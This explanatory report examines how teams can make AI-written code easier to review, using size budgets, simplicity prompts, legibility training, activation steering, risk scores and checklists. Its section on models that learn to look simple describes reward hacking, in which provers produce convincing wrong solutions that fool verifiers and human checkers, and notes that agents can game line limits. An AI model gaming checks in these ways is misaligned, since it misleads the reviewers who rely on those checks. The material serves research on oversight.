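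Some data therefore support the limit of 10, but they concern how many errors code contains, not what share of them reviewers find. How Watson and McCabe handle exceptions may be more useful than the number. They exempt a function that consists of one list of simple cases, because a reader can understand each case separately. For any other function, the team must either stay within the limit or explain in writing why it did not.

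*The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) proposes ten rules for safety-critical code. One limits a function to what fits on a sheet of paper with one statement per line, or about 60 lines. Holzmann argues that people should be able to understand and verify a function as a unit, which is much harder when it runs over several pages. This is plausible, but the one-page limit is a convention, and Watson and McCabe had called that rationale "somewhat archaic" ten years earlier.

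Holzmann reported encouraging results from experimental use of the rules at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), but gave no figures. JPL later made the rules one of the two main sources for its own coding standard. That suggests its engineers found them workable, but it isn't evidence that reviewers caught more flaws. Holzmann also observed that most coding guidelines contain well over 100 rules and have little effect on what developers do, partly because tools can't check compliance. Tools can check limits on line count or complexity score.

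Google's *Small CLs* treats a change of 100 lines as usually reasonable and one of 1,000 lines as usually too large, but it sets no firm limit and leaves the rest to the reviewer's judgement. Graphite, which sells a code review tool, gives a more specific figure in *The ideal PR is 50 lines long*. In its usage data, the developers and repositories that produced the most code had a median change of 40 to 80 lines. This is only a correlation, and it concerns how much code people produce rather than how many flaws reviewers find.

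In late 2025, a draft in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* encouraged new contributors to LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, to keep their first changes below 150 added lines, not counting tests. The developer who proposed this number called it "completely arbitrary" and had chosen it by looking at the sizes of recent changes. Another developer supported the guideline but did not want a hard limit, because a newcomer might be submitting a large piece of work that colleagues at their company had already reviewed several times, and making them send small changes first would have little benefit.

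The proposer then changed the policy's focus from size to whether a human understands the work well enough to answer questions about it. The version LLVM adopted has no line limit. It advises newcomers to start small, and its main test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. Reducing a change's size or complexity is one way to pass, but maintainers decide, because LLVM considers these factors impossible to weigh objectively.

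Two other projects use much smaller line thresholds. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite (the graphics editor, not the review company) bans pull requests written by agents but allows snippets of fewer than 40 lines from AI chat tools if the contributor checks every line and discloses them. The game engine Godot restricts substantial AI-written code and, as Hora and colleagues report, presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. One reason is the common belief that such short changes can't be subject to copyright, which is unrelated to how well people review them.

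Godot's definition of substantial code depends on length, complexity, the part of the program involved and the contributor's experience. Godot's maintainers want people with three or fewer merged pull requests to work on bug fixes and documentation before starting significant projects (Godot, 2026), so the limits loosen as they come to trust a contributor. None of the numbers from LLVM, Graphite or Godot is based on measuring flaws that reviewers missed.

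### A 900-line change and a 300-line budget

Suppose an online shop has signed a contract to sell in Japan, and an AI agent submits a 900-line pull request that adds delivery there. The team's budget is 300 lines of code per pull request. Before rejecting the change, someone sorts the lines:

| Part of the change | Lines | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Table of delivery zones, built by a script from the courier's data | 240 | Exempts it and checks it automatically |
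| Tests | 230 | Counts them separately |
| Renamed variables in unrelated code | 60 | Moves them to another pull request |
| Address formatter that duplicates an existing one | 90 | Has the author delete it and use the existing one |
| Fee and tax rules for Japan | 280 | Keeps them |

The zone table is a generated file, meaning that a fixed script, not an AI, produced it. There is little point in reading it line by line, so the reviewer should look at the script and the source of the data, while an automated check reruns the script and confirms that the result matches the submitted file. Without that check, the exemption would leave 240 lines unverified.

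If tests counted towards the limit, authors could meet it by leaving them out. LLVM's draft limit for new contributors excluded tests, and the Rust Project refuses untested AI-created changes. But reviewers still have to read the tests, so the team should include them when it estimates review time.

Excluding the zone table and tests, the original pull request had 430 lines of code, 130 over budget. After the author deletes the duplicate formatter and moves the variable renaming to its own pull request, 280 remain. Including tests, the reviewer has 510 lines to read, which takes about an hour and a quarter at 400 lines an hour. Reviewing the renaming takes another nine minutes.

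Only the 90 lines of duplicate code were unnecessary, so the budget made the change 10% smaller. Most of the other reduction in review work came from not reading a generated file, which a sensible reviewer might have skipped anyway. If the agent had split the change into three pull requests of 300 lines, it would have met the limit without removing any of the 900 lines.

Now suppose the fee and tax rules alone need 430 lines, and the shop can't launch with only half of them. Google suggests putting a feature like this behind a flag, a switch that keeps it off for customers. The author can then submit the rules in parts and turn them on once all the parts are in place. Google also gives an example that can't be split this way, a change to a widely used function that requires edits to dozens of files at once. The author can still limit that change to a single purpose.

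If the rules can't be divided, the team should allow the 430 lines, with a written explanation and either more time or a second reviewer. The same applies to any task that nobody knows how to do in less code. Cutting the code to fit the limit would probably leave out something the shop needs.

### Meeting a limit without simplifying the code

A change can meet a complexity limit on each function and still become more complex overall. A function with 15 two-way decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 16, which exceeds a limit of 10. Splitting it into two functions with complexities of 8 and 9 meets the limit, but the reviewer still has to follow all 15 decisions and now also has to understand how the two functions work together.

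A second budget, on the total complexity a change adds, deals with this fairly well. Total cyclomatic complexity is the number of two-way decisions plus the number of functions, so each extra function adds one point, and the split raises the total from 16 to 17. That is a small increase to accept when the split makes the code clearer, but the points add up when an author creates layer after layer, as in the delivery-fee example earlier.

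A limit on each change has the opposite weakness, because code can grow a little at a time. The main function in the SlopCodeBench example grew by an average of about 29 lines per stage, and each addition would fit within a 300-line budget. The function would have exceeded Holzmann's limit of about 60 lines early on, so a team has good reason to use both kinds of limit.

Line limits may also encourage dense code. Chandna and colleagues suspected that the length cap in the 2024 reward-training experiment had this effect. This would be a bad trade if the denser code is more confusing. Teams can reduce the temptation by running an automatic formatter before they count lines, much as Holzmann counts one line per statement. A formatter can't untangle a complicated expression, though, so reviewers still need to be able to ask for a longer, clearer version.

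### Flaws that cross the boundary between pull requests

Splitting a change can also separate the places that a reviewer must compare to find a delocalized defect. If Baum's small change had been split into two pull requests, with the definition in the first and the call with the swapped values in the second, the reviewer of the second would not have seen the definition in the diff.

A simple model suggests how often this might happen. If a flaw depends on two lines at random positions in a change, and the author cuts the change into k equal parts, the probability that the lines end up in different parts is

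1 − 1/k

For three parts, that is two-thirds. The true figure is probably lower, because related lines tend to be near each other and a careful author keeps them together. An agent that splits the change wherever the line count reaches 300 will separate more of them than a careful author would.

The change in Di Biase's experiment on splitting was too short to show how serious this risk is for large changes, and nobody seems to have measured that.

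It is best to split changes by purpose rather than length. *Small CLs* describes the right size as one self-contained change. In *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, Baum and Schneider argue for leaving changes at their "smallest natural size" and improving the tools that help people review large ones. Many of the 24 software professionals they interviewed complained about large changes, but Baum and Schneider still opposed forcing every change to be very small. Very small changes can create overhead and duplicate work, and a change should at least compile by itself.

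When a series of changes is unavoidable, reviewers need to see how its parts fit together. Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, lets authors link dependent changes so that a reviewer can see the progression before any of it is merged. For large work, it also recommends a design document for the whole series. Ideally, the same person should review every part and then look at the combined diff. This takes extra time, which is another reason to delete unnecessary code before splitting the rest.

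### Setting the budget by the task

A fixed limit is too strict for hard tasks and too generous for easy ones. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote a 65-line repair for a one-line bug, which would be well within a 300-line budget.

A team could instead set the limit relative to what the task should need. Someone who knows the code estimates the number of lines, E, before the author starts, and the budget is

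B = max(20, 1.5 × E)

The numbers 20 and 1.5 are invented. For a bug that should take one line to fix, the budget is 20 lines, so the 65-line repair needs an explanation. If the reviewer expected the Japanese delivery rules to take 250 lines, the budget is 375, which rules out the original 430 lines and allows the 280 that remained. A migration that should take 1,000 lines has a budget of 1,500.

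This comes closer to the definition of unnecessary complexity, because it compares the change with an idea of a simpler solution. But an estimate is a weaker basis for comparison than working code. The person making it may overlook a requirement, and an author who supplies their own estimate has a reason to make it high. Exceeding the budget should therefore prompt a conversation rather than an automatic rejection.

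Some projects already have a natural time to make the estimate. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), the terminal program Ghostty asks contributors to link each pull request to an issue that maintainers have already accepted. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires advance approval for significant changes. In a policy that Hora and colleagues quote, its maintainers complain of unsolicited 1,000-line pull requests that are obviously AI-generated. When maintainers approve an idea, they could also say roughly how much code they expect.

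A change can stay within a budget set relative to its task and still overload the reviewer. The 1,500-line migration may contain no surplus code, but it would take nearly four hours to read at 400 lines an hour. A team also needs a fixed size threshold, above which it schedules several sessions or brings in another reviewer.

### Whether limits help reviewers find more flaws

No published before-and-after study seems to have tested whether a size limit changed the number of flaws reviewers found. Hora and colleagues leave the effects of the countermeasures they identified to future research. The policies are also very new. Of the 92 dedicated AI policy files whose history Hora and colleagues traced, 84 date from 2026.

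The Rust Project is treating its rules as an experiment. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, lists questions the project hopes to answer, such as whether contributors are learning and whether they come back. These questions matter to a project that relies on volunteers, and Nelson points out that much of reviewing is deciding whether a change is a good idea at all. However, the answers won't show whether reviewers miss fewer flaws.

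Comparing the number of flaws found per pull request before and after a limit could easily mislead. Suppose pull requests used to have 900 lines and nine flaws, of which reviewers found three. After the team introduces a 300-line limit, authors split the same work into three pull requests with three flaws each, and reviewers find one in each. The number found per pull request has fallen by two-thirds, but the detection rate is still one-third. If the limit leads authors to write better code, reviewers may also find fewer flaws because the code contains fewer.

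A proper trial would compare the original change with a version that met the budget, with the same seeded defects in both. It would need to test shortening and splitting separately, because only shortening reduces the amount of code reviewers must read. A company could also introduce a limit in some teams before others and track the bugs that reach customers, although it would need many teams and months of data to detect a moderate effect.

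## Simplicity requirements: getting models to write plainer code

A complexity budget takes effect only after someone has written too much code. With a simplicity requirement, people try to get plainer code from the model to begin with, or have the model simplify its work before review. They can do this at four points:

| Point | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Anyone who uses the model | The model may leave out something the code needs |
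| Rewriting pass after the code works | Anyone who uses the model | Another run, which may break working code |
| Reward during training | The model's developer | The model may become less accurate |
| Adjustment of internal activations | Anyone who can run their own copy of the model | Strong adjustments make the output worse |

### Asking for simple code

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that its Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models tend to over-engineer code by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. The guide suggests telling the models to change only what the user asked for or the task clearly needs. Its sample instruction also rules out helper functions for one-time operations and error handling for situations that can't arise.

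Newer models have similar habits. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes the instruction "do the simplest thing that works well" for users who find that the model restructures code unasked at high effort settings. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that Opus 5 can add unrequested steps. Kilo's *SOTA Models Should Learn to KISS (Fable 5 Experiment)* describes a case in which Fable 5 wrote a valid fix that would suit a larger application, when a smaller fix would have met the requirements. Kilo cautions against generalising from a single example.

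Anthropic gives no figures for how much these instructions simplify code, so a team should try them on a few of its own tasks and compare the diffs. Lowering the effort setting instead does not reliably simplify code. On the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, Opus 5.5 wrote more verbose code at medium effort than at very high effort.

The instruction about error handling is the riskiest. A check on the order total in the delivery-fee function is surplus if the calling code already makes it. But if the model has misread the calling code, leaving the check out creates a flaw that the diff won't show. Goel and colleagues found that removing a surplus block usually changed how the code behaved, so omitting such blocks often affects how the program handles unusual input. The team could have the model list omitted checks in the pull request description.

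Long lists of rules can also give a model conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests in which Claude received instructions both to document code as appropriate and to add no comments. The company deleted more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. The deleted text included a rule to write no comments by default, and the new text includes an instruction to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code.

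That result covers all kinds of instructions, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its evaluations measured complexity. Still, the result suggests that recent models need only a short request. Matching the surrounding code should help reviewers who know the project, but if that code is bloated, the new code will probably be bloated too.

### Rewriting code that already works

A model can also simplify its code after the tests pass. Anthropic's general guide describes a common pattern in which the model writes a draft, reviews it against stated criteria and then revises it. If the model does this before the pull request opens, the reviewer reads only the final version. The tests need to run again after the revision, because it can break working code.

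The main evidence on how well agents do this comes from a paper presented at the 2026 conference on Mining Software Repositories (MSR). Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, collected 1,382,314 commits (saved sets of changes) by five coding agents. They searched the commit messages for words such as "readability" and "clarity" and found 4,115 matches, of which 577 changed Python code. They were able to measure 403 of these before and after the change:

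| Measure | Median change | Mean change | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability index | −0.12 | −3.25 | Fell in 56.1% of commits |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0 | +3.13 | Rose in 42.7%, fell in 9.7% |
| All lines | +6 | +27.6 | Rose in 71.5% |
| Lines without blanks and comments | +2.6 | +18.5 | Not reported |

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that these commits often made the code worse by traditional measures. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the code became harder to read, since the maintainability index mostly tracks length. Consider a compact version of the delivery-fee function:

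```python
def delivery_fee(total, express):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 9 if express else 4
```

Rewriting this as the plain six-line version lowers the maintainability index from 80 to 70 and leaves cyclomatic complexity at 3. The rewrite is probably still an improvement, because Gopstein and colleagues found that compact conditions of this kind confuse readers. It would also lower cognitive complexity, which Horikawa and colleagues did not measure, from 3 to 2.

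The rise in cyclomatic complexity is harder to dismiss, because comments and layout don't affect it. Some of it may come from splitting long functions, if the tool added up the scores of all the functions in a file. Much of it probably comes from new features, since a commit that tidies a few names rarely needs 18 more lines of working code. An agent might mention "clarity" in the message for a commit that mainly does something else, and Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that some commits mixed unrelated changes. They also didn't measure people's readability commits in the same way, so we can't tell from the study whether agents do worse than people.

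For a typical commit, then, the scores hardly moved, and the small fall in the maintainability index is weak evidence of harm. The lack of simplification is more telling. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 231 commits and judged that 42.4% dealt with complex, long or inadequate logic, but cyclomatic complexity fell in only 9.7% of the commits they measured. Just 10% of the sample dealt with unnecessary code. (The paper compares this with 13.2% for people, but the human percentages add up to 100 and the agents' to more than 126, so they aren't directly comparable.)

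These agents are older than today's leading models, which may do better. Even so, reviewers shouldn't assume that a commit labeled "improve readability" makes the code shorter. A team that wants less code should ask the agent to delete code, then check that it did.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Instructions and rewriting passes leave the model itself unchanged, but training can change how it writes. In the best-known attempt to train a model for legibility, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems.

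In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

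This seems to conflict with the 2024 programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding full correctness misled people less than rewarding success on two simple tests. The difference may come from what each reward measured. The mathematics reward depended only on the final answer, so the written steps could become nonsense, whereas the programming tests ran the code itself, which could become bloated but still had to work.

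Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models together. The prover wrote solutions, and the verifier, with roughly a thousandth of the prover's training computation, judged them. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned the most for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

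The sneaky role gave the verifier practice with convincing mistakes. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to approximate these two properties.

By the last round, the helpful prover's solutions were correct much more often than the original model's, and contractors judged them about as accurately. The researchers were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. But the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness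 alone.

A tax of that size could cancel the benefit to reviewers. Out of 100 problems, the legible model gets 40 wrong and the other model gets 20 wrong. If people miss a share *m* of the legible model's wrong solutions and twice that share of the other model's, then

40 × *m* = 20 × 2*m*

and the same number of wrong solutions gets past them in both cases. This is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI's "nearly twice" also counts correct solutions that people rejected. Still, legible output has to improve people's judgement a great deal to make up for twice as many mistakes.

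Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by training one model to get the right answer and another, the translator, to rewrite its solution in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator lost reward when it made the first model's wrong answers convincing. The first model's solutions were right on 57.0% of the test problems before translation and 56.9% after. A model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs got only 22.3% right.

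This is encouraging for rewriting passes because it suggests that a model can tidy a solution without changing its answer. However, the models were small and old, and the comparison model scored very low, so the improvement might have been smaller against a better-tuned one. Kim and Lee say the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately. They also counted a translation as faithful if it kept the final answer. A rewritten program needs a stricter check because it must behave correctly on every input that matters.

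Kirchner and colleagues illustrate illegible output with sorting code, but neither paper involved training a model to write programs. A developer who wanted to reward plain code would need a way to score it. One possibility is FrontierCode, a benchmark in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 (its published account of how it tested the model). According to Digital Applied (2026), the benchmark grades patches to real projects using hidden tests, a rubric and checks for undesirable patterns. On the hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The score combines correctness with quality, so Fable 5's higher score doesn't show that its code was simpler. But a developer could use similar checks as a training reward, and a team could use them to decide which patches go to a reviewer.

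### Steering a model towards readable code

Someone who can run their own copy of a model can also change its output without retraining it, through a method called activation steering. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as clear naming, and push the activations in that direction while the model writes.

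Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, used it for three traits at once: more comments, better names and lower cyclomatic complexity. Their method works as follows:

1. Take pairs of code samples that differ in one trait, such as the same function with clear and obscure names.
2. Run both samples through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other.
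3. Find the main direction of these differences for each trait, while keeping the three directions at right angles so that they interfere less with one another.
4. Add the directions to the activations in selected layers when the model runs.

For a layer where all three apply, the last step is

h′ = h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

where h is the original list of activations, h′ the adjusted one, each d a direction and each c the strength of the push. A user who wants clearer names but no extra comments can raise one strength and set another to zero.

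Gao and colleagues tested three models that are small by current standards: DeepSeek-R1 14B, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and CodeLlama 13B. At the steering strengths they recommend, correctness fell by 0.79%, 0.95% and 0.28% respectively. Stronger steering did more damage. They cite earlier work by Wolf and colleagues in which the benefit of steering grew in proportion to its strength, but the harm grew with the square of the strength. If that holds here, halving the strength gives up half the benefit and avoids three-quarters of the harm.

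The correctness figures, though, measure how often the steered models picked the correct piece of code from four options, not how often they wrote working programs. The readability results mostly come from questions such as whether some code's cyclomatic complexity was low, which steering made the models more likely to answer correctly. A model may be able to recognise readable code without writing it.

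Gao and colleagues have some evidence about how steering affects writing. For every model and trait, steering raised the probability of a readable version of code relative to an unreadable version of the same code. The shifts were statistically significant, but the researchers didn't ask people to read any code the steered models had written.

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) provides more direct evidence that steering affects the code a model writes. Steering changed which programming languages and libraries three models chose, sometimes even when they were prompted to use something else. Strong steering again made the output worse. Choosing a library is much simpler than writing plain code, so these results support the technique but don't show that it works for simplicity.

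The chosen traits also define simplicity imperfectly. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the version with more comments adds a line explaining that the code splits a string into words, reverses them and joins them again. An experienced reviewer gains little from this line because the code is already fairly clear. In another example, the low-complexity version does the whole job in one expression, while the high-complexity version uses a short loop that a beginner might find easier to follow.

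### A model that learns to look simple

With all of these methods, a model can meet a simplicity requirement without making its code easier to check. This problem is most serious in training, where a reward for low cognitive complexity would favour the layered delivery-fee code from earlier, which scores zero, and a reward for fewer lines would favour the compact version above.

Replacing the formula with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a model trained with an automated checker can learn to get a favourable verdict "by other means". Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training provers to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right. They counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computation could still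 be fooled this way until the fourth round of training. Verifiers with a hundredth resisted every attack after the first round, for as long as the researchers kept trying.

A better-trained verifier is therefore harder to fool, but a bigger one isn't always. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, which is a reason to be wary of having a coding model judge the simplicity of its own work.

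The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler over the rounds, and contractors got worse at spotting them. This finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, and the prover was rewarded for being wrong, so it doesn't show that an ordinary request for simple code leads to subtle mistakes. The finding is still a reason to include wrong solutions in any test of legibility. If people approve more of everything, they will accept more correct solutions and seem to be doing better, even as they miss more mistakes.

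Experimenters could test a simplicity requirement on human reviewers with the same design as a trial of complexity budgets, seeding equivalent defects in code that a model wrote with and without the requirement. They should also record the reviewers' confidence. If the plainer-looking code raised confidence but not the detection rate, the requirement would have improved only the code's appearance.

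The requirement might also change the mistakes the model makes, so the experimenters should supplement seeded defects with some of the model's own faulty solutions from each condition, especially ones that lack a necessary check. They should also count how often the code from each condition fails before review, since a legibility tax (correctness lost by making code easier to read) could outweigh an improvement in detection.

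Such a test would not have to be very large. Suppose the requirement raised the detection rate from 35%, the average on the large changes in Baum's experiment, to 50%. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 170 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each reviewer looked for ten flaws, that would take 17 reviewers per group in theory, but more in practice because one person's results are not independent of each other.

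## Automated metrics and checklists for directing reviewers' attention

A team can also leave the code as it is and choose which parts its reviewers read most carefully. Without planning to, reviewers already spend less time on the files that come last. Rahman and colleagues call for review tools that help people spread their attention deliberately. This is hard to do unaided with AI-written code because, as *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out, a language model presents all its code with the same confidence.

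### How a risk score works

Unlike a complexity score, which describes the code itself, a risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause problems, based largely on past changes. *KG-Commit* (2026) lists the standard inputs: the size of the change, how widely it is spread across the program, the history of the code and the author's experience. Prediction models are usually trained on past changes that the SZZ method has labeled as the source of bugs, so its labeling errors end up in their training data.

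Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built a simpler tool called Gherald. It gives separate scores for the author, the files and the methods (functions that belong to a class). The author's score is

author risk = 1 − (E + A + F) / 3

where E reflects how many changes the author has made to the project, A how many of them are recent, and F how large a part the author has played in earlier changes to the same files. Each is relative to other authors and runs from 0 to 1. A newcomer with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 has a risk of 0.8.

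For a file, the score is

file risk = log(C + 2) × (B + 1) / (C − B + 1)

where C is the number of recent changes and B the number of recent bugs. Older events count for less, so a bug from a year ago counts half as much as one from today. Suppose two files both have a C of 8, but one has had no bugs and the other has a B of 3. The fraction is 1/9 for the first file and 4/6 for the second, which makes the second six times as risky. The logarithm raises the score of files that change often. Methods use the same formula.

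None of these scores depends on what the new code looks like. The plain and layered versions of the delivery-fee function would get the same author and file scores if the same person added them to the same file. Size is usually the best predictor of flaws, but Yu and colleagues left it out because reviewers can already see it and their experiment used small changes. A team worried about bloated code therefore also needs a measure of size or complexity.

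Gherald also averages the scores of all the files in a change, so a single problematic file among ten may not stand out. Reviewers should look at the individual file scores, which the tool shows.

The author's score is harder to interpret when the author is an AI agent. An agent that has submitted thousands of changes would count as highly experienced, even if a new model now runs it. Meta looks at the type of task instead. Adams and colleagues describe saved sets of instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can skip human review only after the runbook has gone 60 days without causing an incident, with few of its changes rejected by reviewers or later reverted.

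### The Gherald experiment

Yu and colleagues tested whether their scores help reviewers. They recruited graduate students and people from online programming forums, and gave each participant three changes to a Java library of helper functions, each at most 200 lines long. Participants first ranked the changes by risk, then reviewed each one for mistakes in what the code did. They did not know how many flaws there were, and one of the three changes had no known flaw.

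| Result | With Gherald (26 people) | Without Gherald (22 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of changes ranked in the right order | 77% | 53% | 0.012 |
| Known flaws found | 30% | 12% | 0.03 |
| People who found at least one flaw | 13 | 5 | Not reported |
| Known flaws found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.0503 |

The correct order ranks changes by known flaws per line. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right, so people without the tool had almost no idea which changes were risky. People with it found a larger share of the flaws and apparently found them faster, although the difference in speed just missed statistical significance.

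This is the best direct evidence that a risk score can raise the detection rate, but it probably overstates the benefit. To test whether an accurate score would help, the researchers chose changes whose risk scores matched their actual flaws. Real scores are less reliable. Before building Gherald, they tried an existing prediction model on the same library. Only 30% of its warnings were right, and it caught 12% of the faulty changes.

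The result for detection is also statistically fragile. The researchers tested only for an improvement, and a test for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value to 0.06. They wanted 106 participants, but only 48 of the 90 who finished passed the validity checks. Every participant also reviewed the same high-risk change along with two others, so the benefit may come largely from one piece of code. Knowing that code is risky doesn't help much if the reviewer doesn't know enough to see what is wrong with it. In the two sets with the most flaws, which involved unusual number formats, just one person in each group found any.

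For a large change, reviewers also need to know where to look. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta want to know why a model classifies their changes as risky. The researchers therefore highlighted the two blocks of code that had the most weight in the model's internal calculations. For changes that had caused outages, the highlights covered the lines responsible in 53.85% of cases and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. The highlights are a useful place to start, but a reviewer who read only those would miss the cause nearly half the time.

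### Ten changes and time to read three

Suppose a reviewer at the online shop has ten changes waiting and time to read three of them closely. Exactly one is faulty. A close reading finds the flaw 60% of the time, and a quick look finds it 15% of the time. A good risk score gives these estimates, which are invented, like the other figures in the example:

| Change | Lines | Chance that this is the faulty one |
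|---|---|---|
| New discount codes | 180 | 30% |
| Retrying failed payments | 45 | 25% |
| Restocking cancelled orders | 70 | 20% |
| Search filters | 420 | 8% |
| Japanese address form | 280 | 6% |
| Confirmation email | 60 | 4% |
| Product page layout | 310 | 3% |
| Monthly sales report | 150 | 2% |
| Threshold for free delivery | 2 | 1% |
| Links at the foot of the page | 12 | 1% |

A reviewer who picks three changes at random has a 30% chance of including the faulty one, so the chance of finding the flaw is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 15% = 28.5%. The three changes with the highest risk scores include the faulty one 75% of the time, so picking those instead raises the chance to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 15%, or about 49%, with no extra work. If the score were uninformative, the chance would stay at 28.5%.

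Now suppose the flaw is in the delivery threshold, where the author wrote `>=` instead of `>`. The reviewer follows the score and concentrates on other code, so this change gets only a quick look and the chance of finding the flaw falls to 15%, about half what it would be with a random choice. This can happen even when the score is right, since a 1% chance comes up about once in every hundred batches.

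The reviewer can reduce this risk by also reading the two-line change closely. The three riskiest changes already total 295 lines, so this adds little work, apart from checking which threshold the shop wanted. *KG-Commit* describes a common method that ranks changes by the likelihood of a flaw per unit of inspection effort. If effort is measured in lines, the delivery change ranks second, after the payment change.

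A team can also choose some of the changes it reads closely at random. If the reviewer reads the two riskiest changes and one of the other eight at random, the overall chance of finding the flaw is about 42% instead of 49%, but every low-scoring change has some chance of a close reading, and the team gradually learns how often low-scoring changes contain flaws.

According to Liu and colleagues, about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the company's risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If both figures hold, 100,000 changes would include 200 harmful ones, with 120 among the 10,000 flagged changes and 80 among the other 90,000. A flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, but almost 99% of flagged changes would be harmless.

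An older score, from a simple statistical model, did less well. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that holding back the 10% of changes the model rated riskiest caught 27.9% of severe faults. Holding back half of all changes still missed about 15% of severe faults.

A risk score also can't make a close reading more effective. If the riskiest change is as large and complex as those in Baum's experiment, a reviewer who reads it closely will probably still miss most of its flaws.

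### Checklists for simple and complex reviews

A checklist directs attention within a change by listing what to look for, such as wrong boundary checks or missing error handling. Horizons' *Checklists make for better software* describes an experiment on checklists that Gonçalves and colleagues published in 2022. They had 70 professional developers from an outsourcing company in India review the three changes that Baum and colleagues had used, one small and two large. Most of the developers rarely reviewed code.

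The researchers randomly assigned each developer to one of three conditions:

- No guidance.
- A plain checklist of 18 items, which the developer could use in any order.
- A guided checklist with the same items, which took the developer through the code one class and one method at a time and highlighted the part to check.

The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, while the plain checklist seemed to help with the more complex of the two large changes. Reviewers who used the plain checklist on that change tended to find more flaws and find them faster. Gonçalves told Horizons that the guided checklist didn't help with complex code because it restricted how people could approach the review. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. People who used the guided checklist took about half an hour longer on average.

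The evidence for these benefits is weak because the developers found so few flaws. Across all three conditions, they found 12.5% of the flaws in the small change, 7.5% in one large change and 2.4% in the other, or about one flaw for every four reviewers. The more experienced participants in Baum's experiment had found over four times as large a share. With numbers this small, a few more or fewer finds could create or remove a difference between conditions. The apparent benefit of the guided checklist disappeared when the researchers accounted for stress, hours already worked that day and time spent on the review.

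The checklists also had an advantage they would lack in practice. The researchers knew where the flaws were and made sure at least one item was relevant to each flaw, although no item pointed to one directly.

The low detection rates are probably explained better by the developers' poor understanding of the code than by the design of the checklists. On average, the developers correctly answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the two large changes. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check the order of the values in a call, but the reviewer still has to work out the correct order. The results therefore give inexperienced reviewers some reason to try a plain checklist on complex changes, but they provide little evidence about experts.

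### AI reviewers and large changes

Triage is still useful when AI reviewers can read every line of every change, because they too do worse on large changes. Yang and colleagues tested agents on known bugs and found that the odds of catching a bug were about 41% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the size of the change (on a logarithmic scale). The odds were also lower when a change mixed several kinds of work, such as code, tests and configuration. They were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for bugs that required wider knowledge.

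The number of files a security flaw involves may sometimes affect detection more than the size of the change does. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to software such as the Firefox browser. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Size was only weakly associated with detection, but the average rate fell from 69.6% for flaws that involved one file to 38.5% for those that involved five or more. The gap persisted among changes of similar size. AI reviewers thus seem to have trouble with delocalized defects, as people do.

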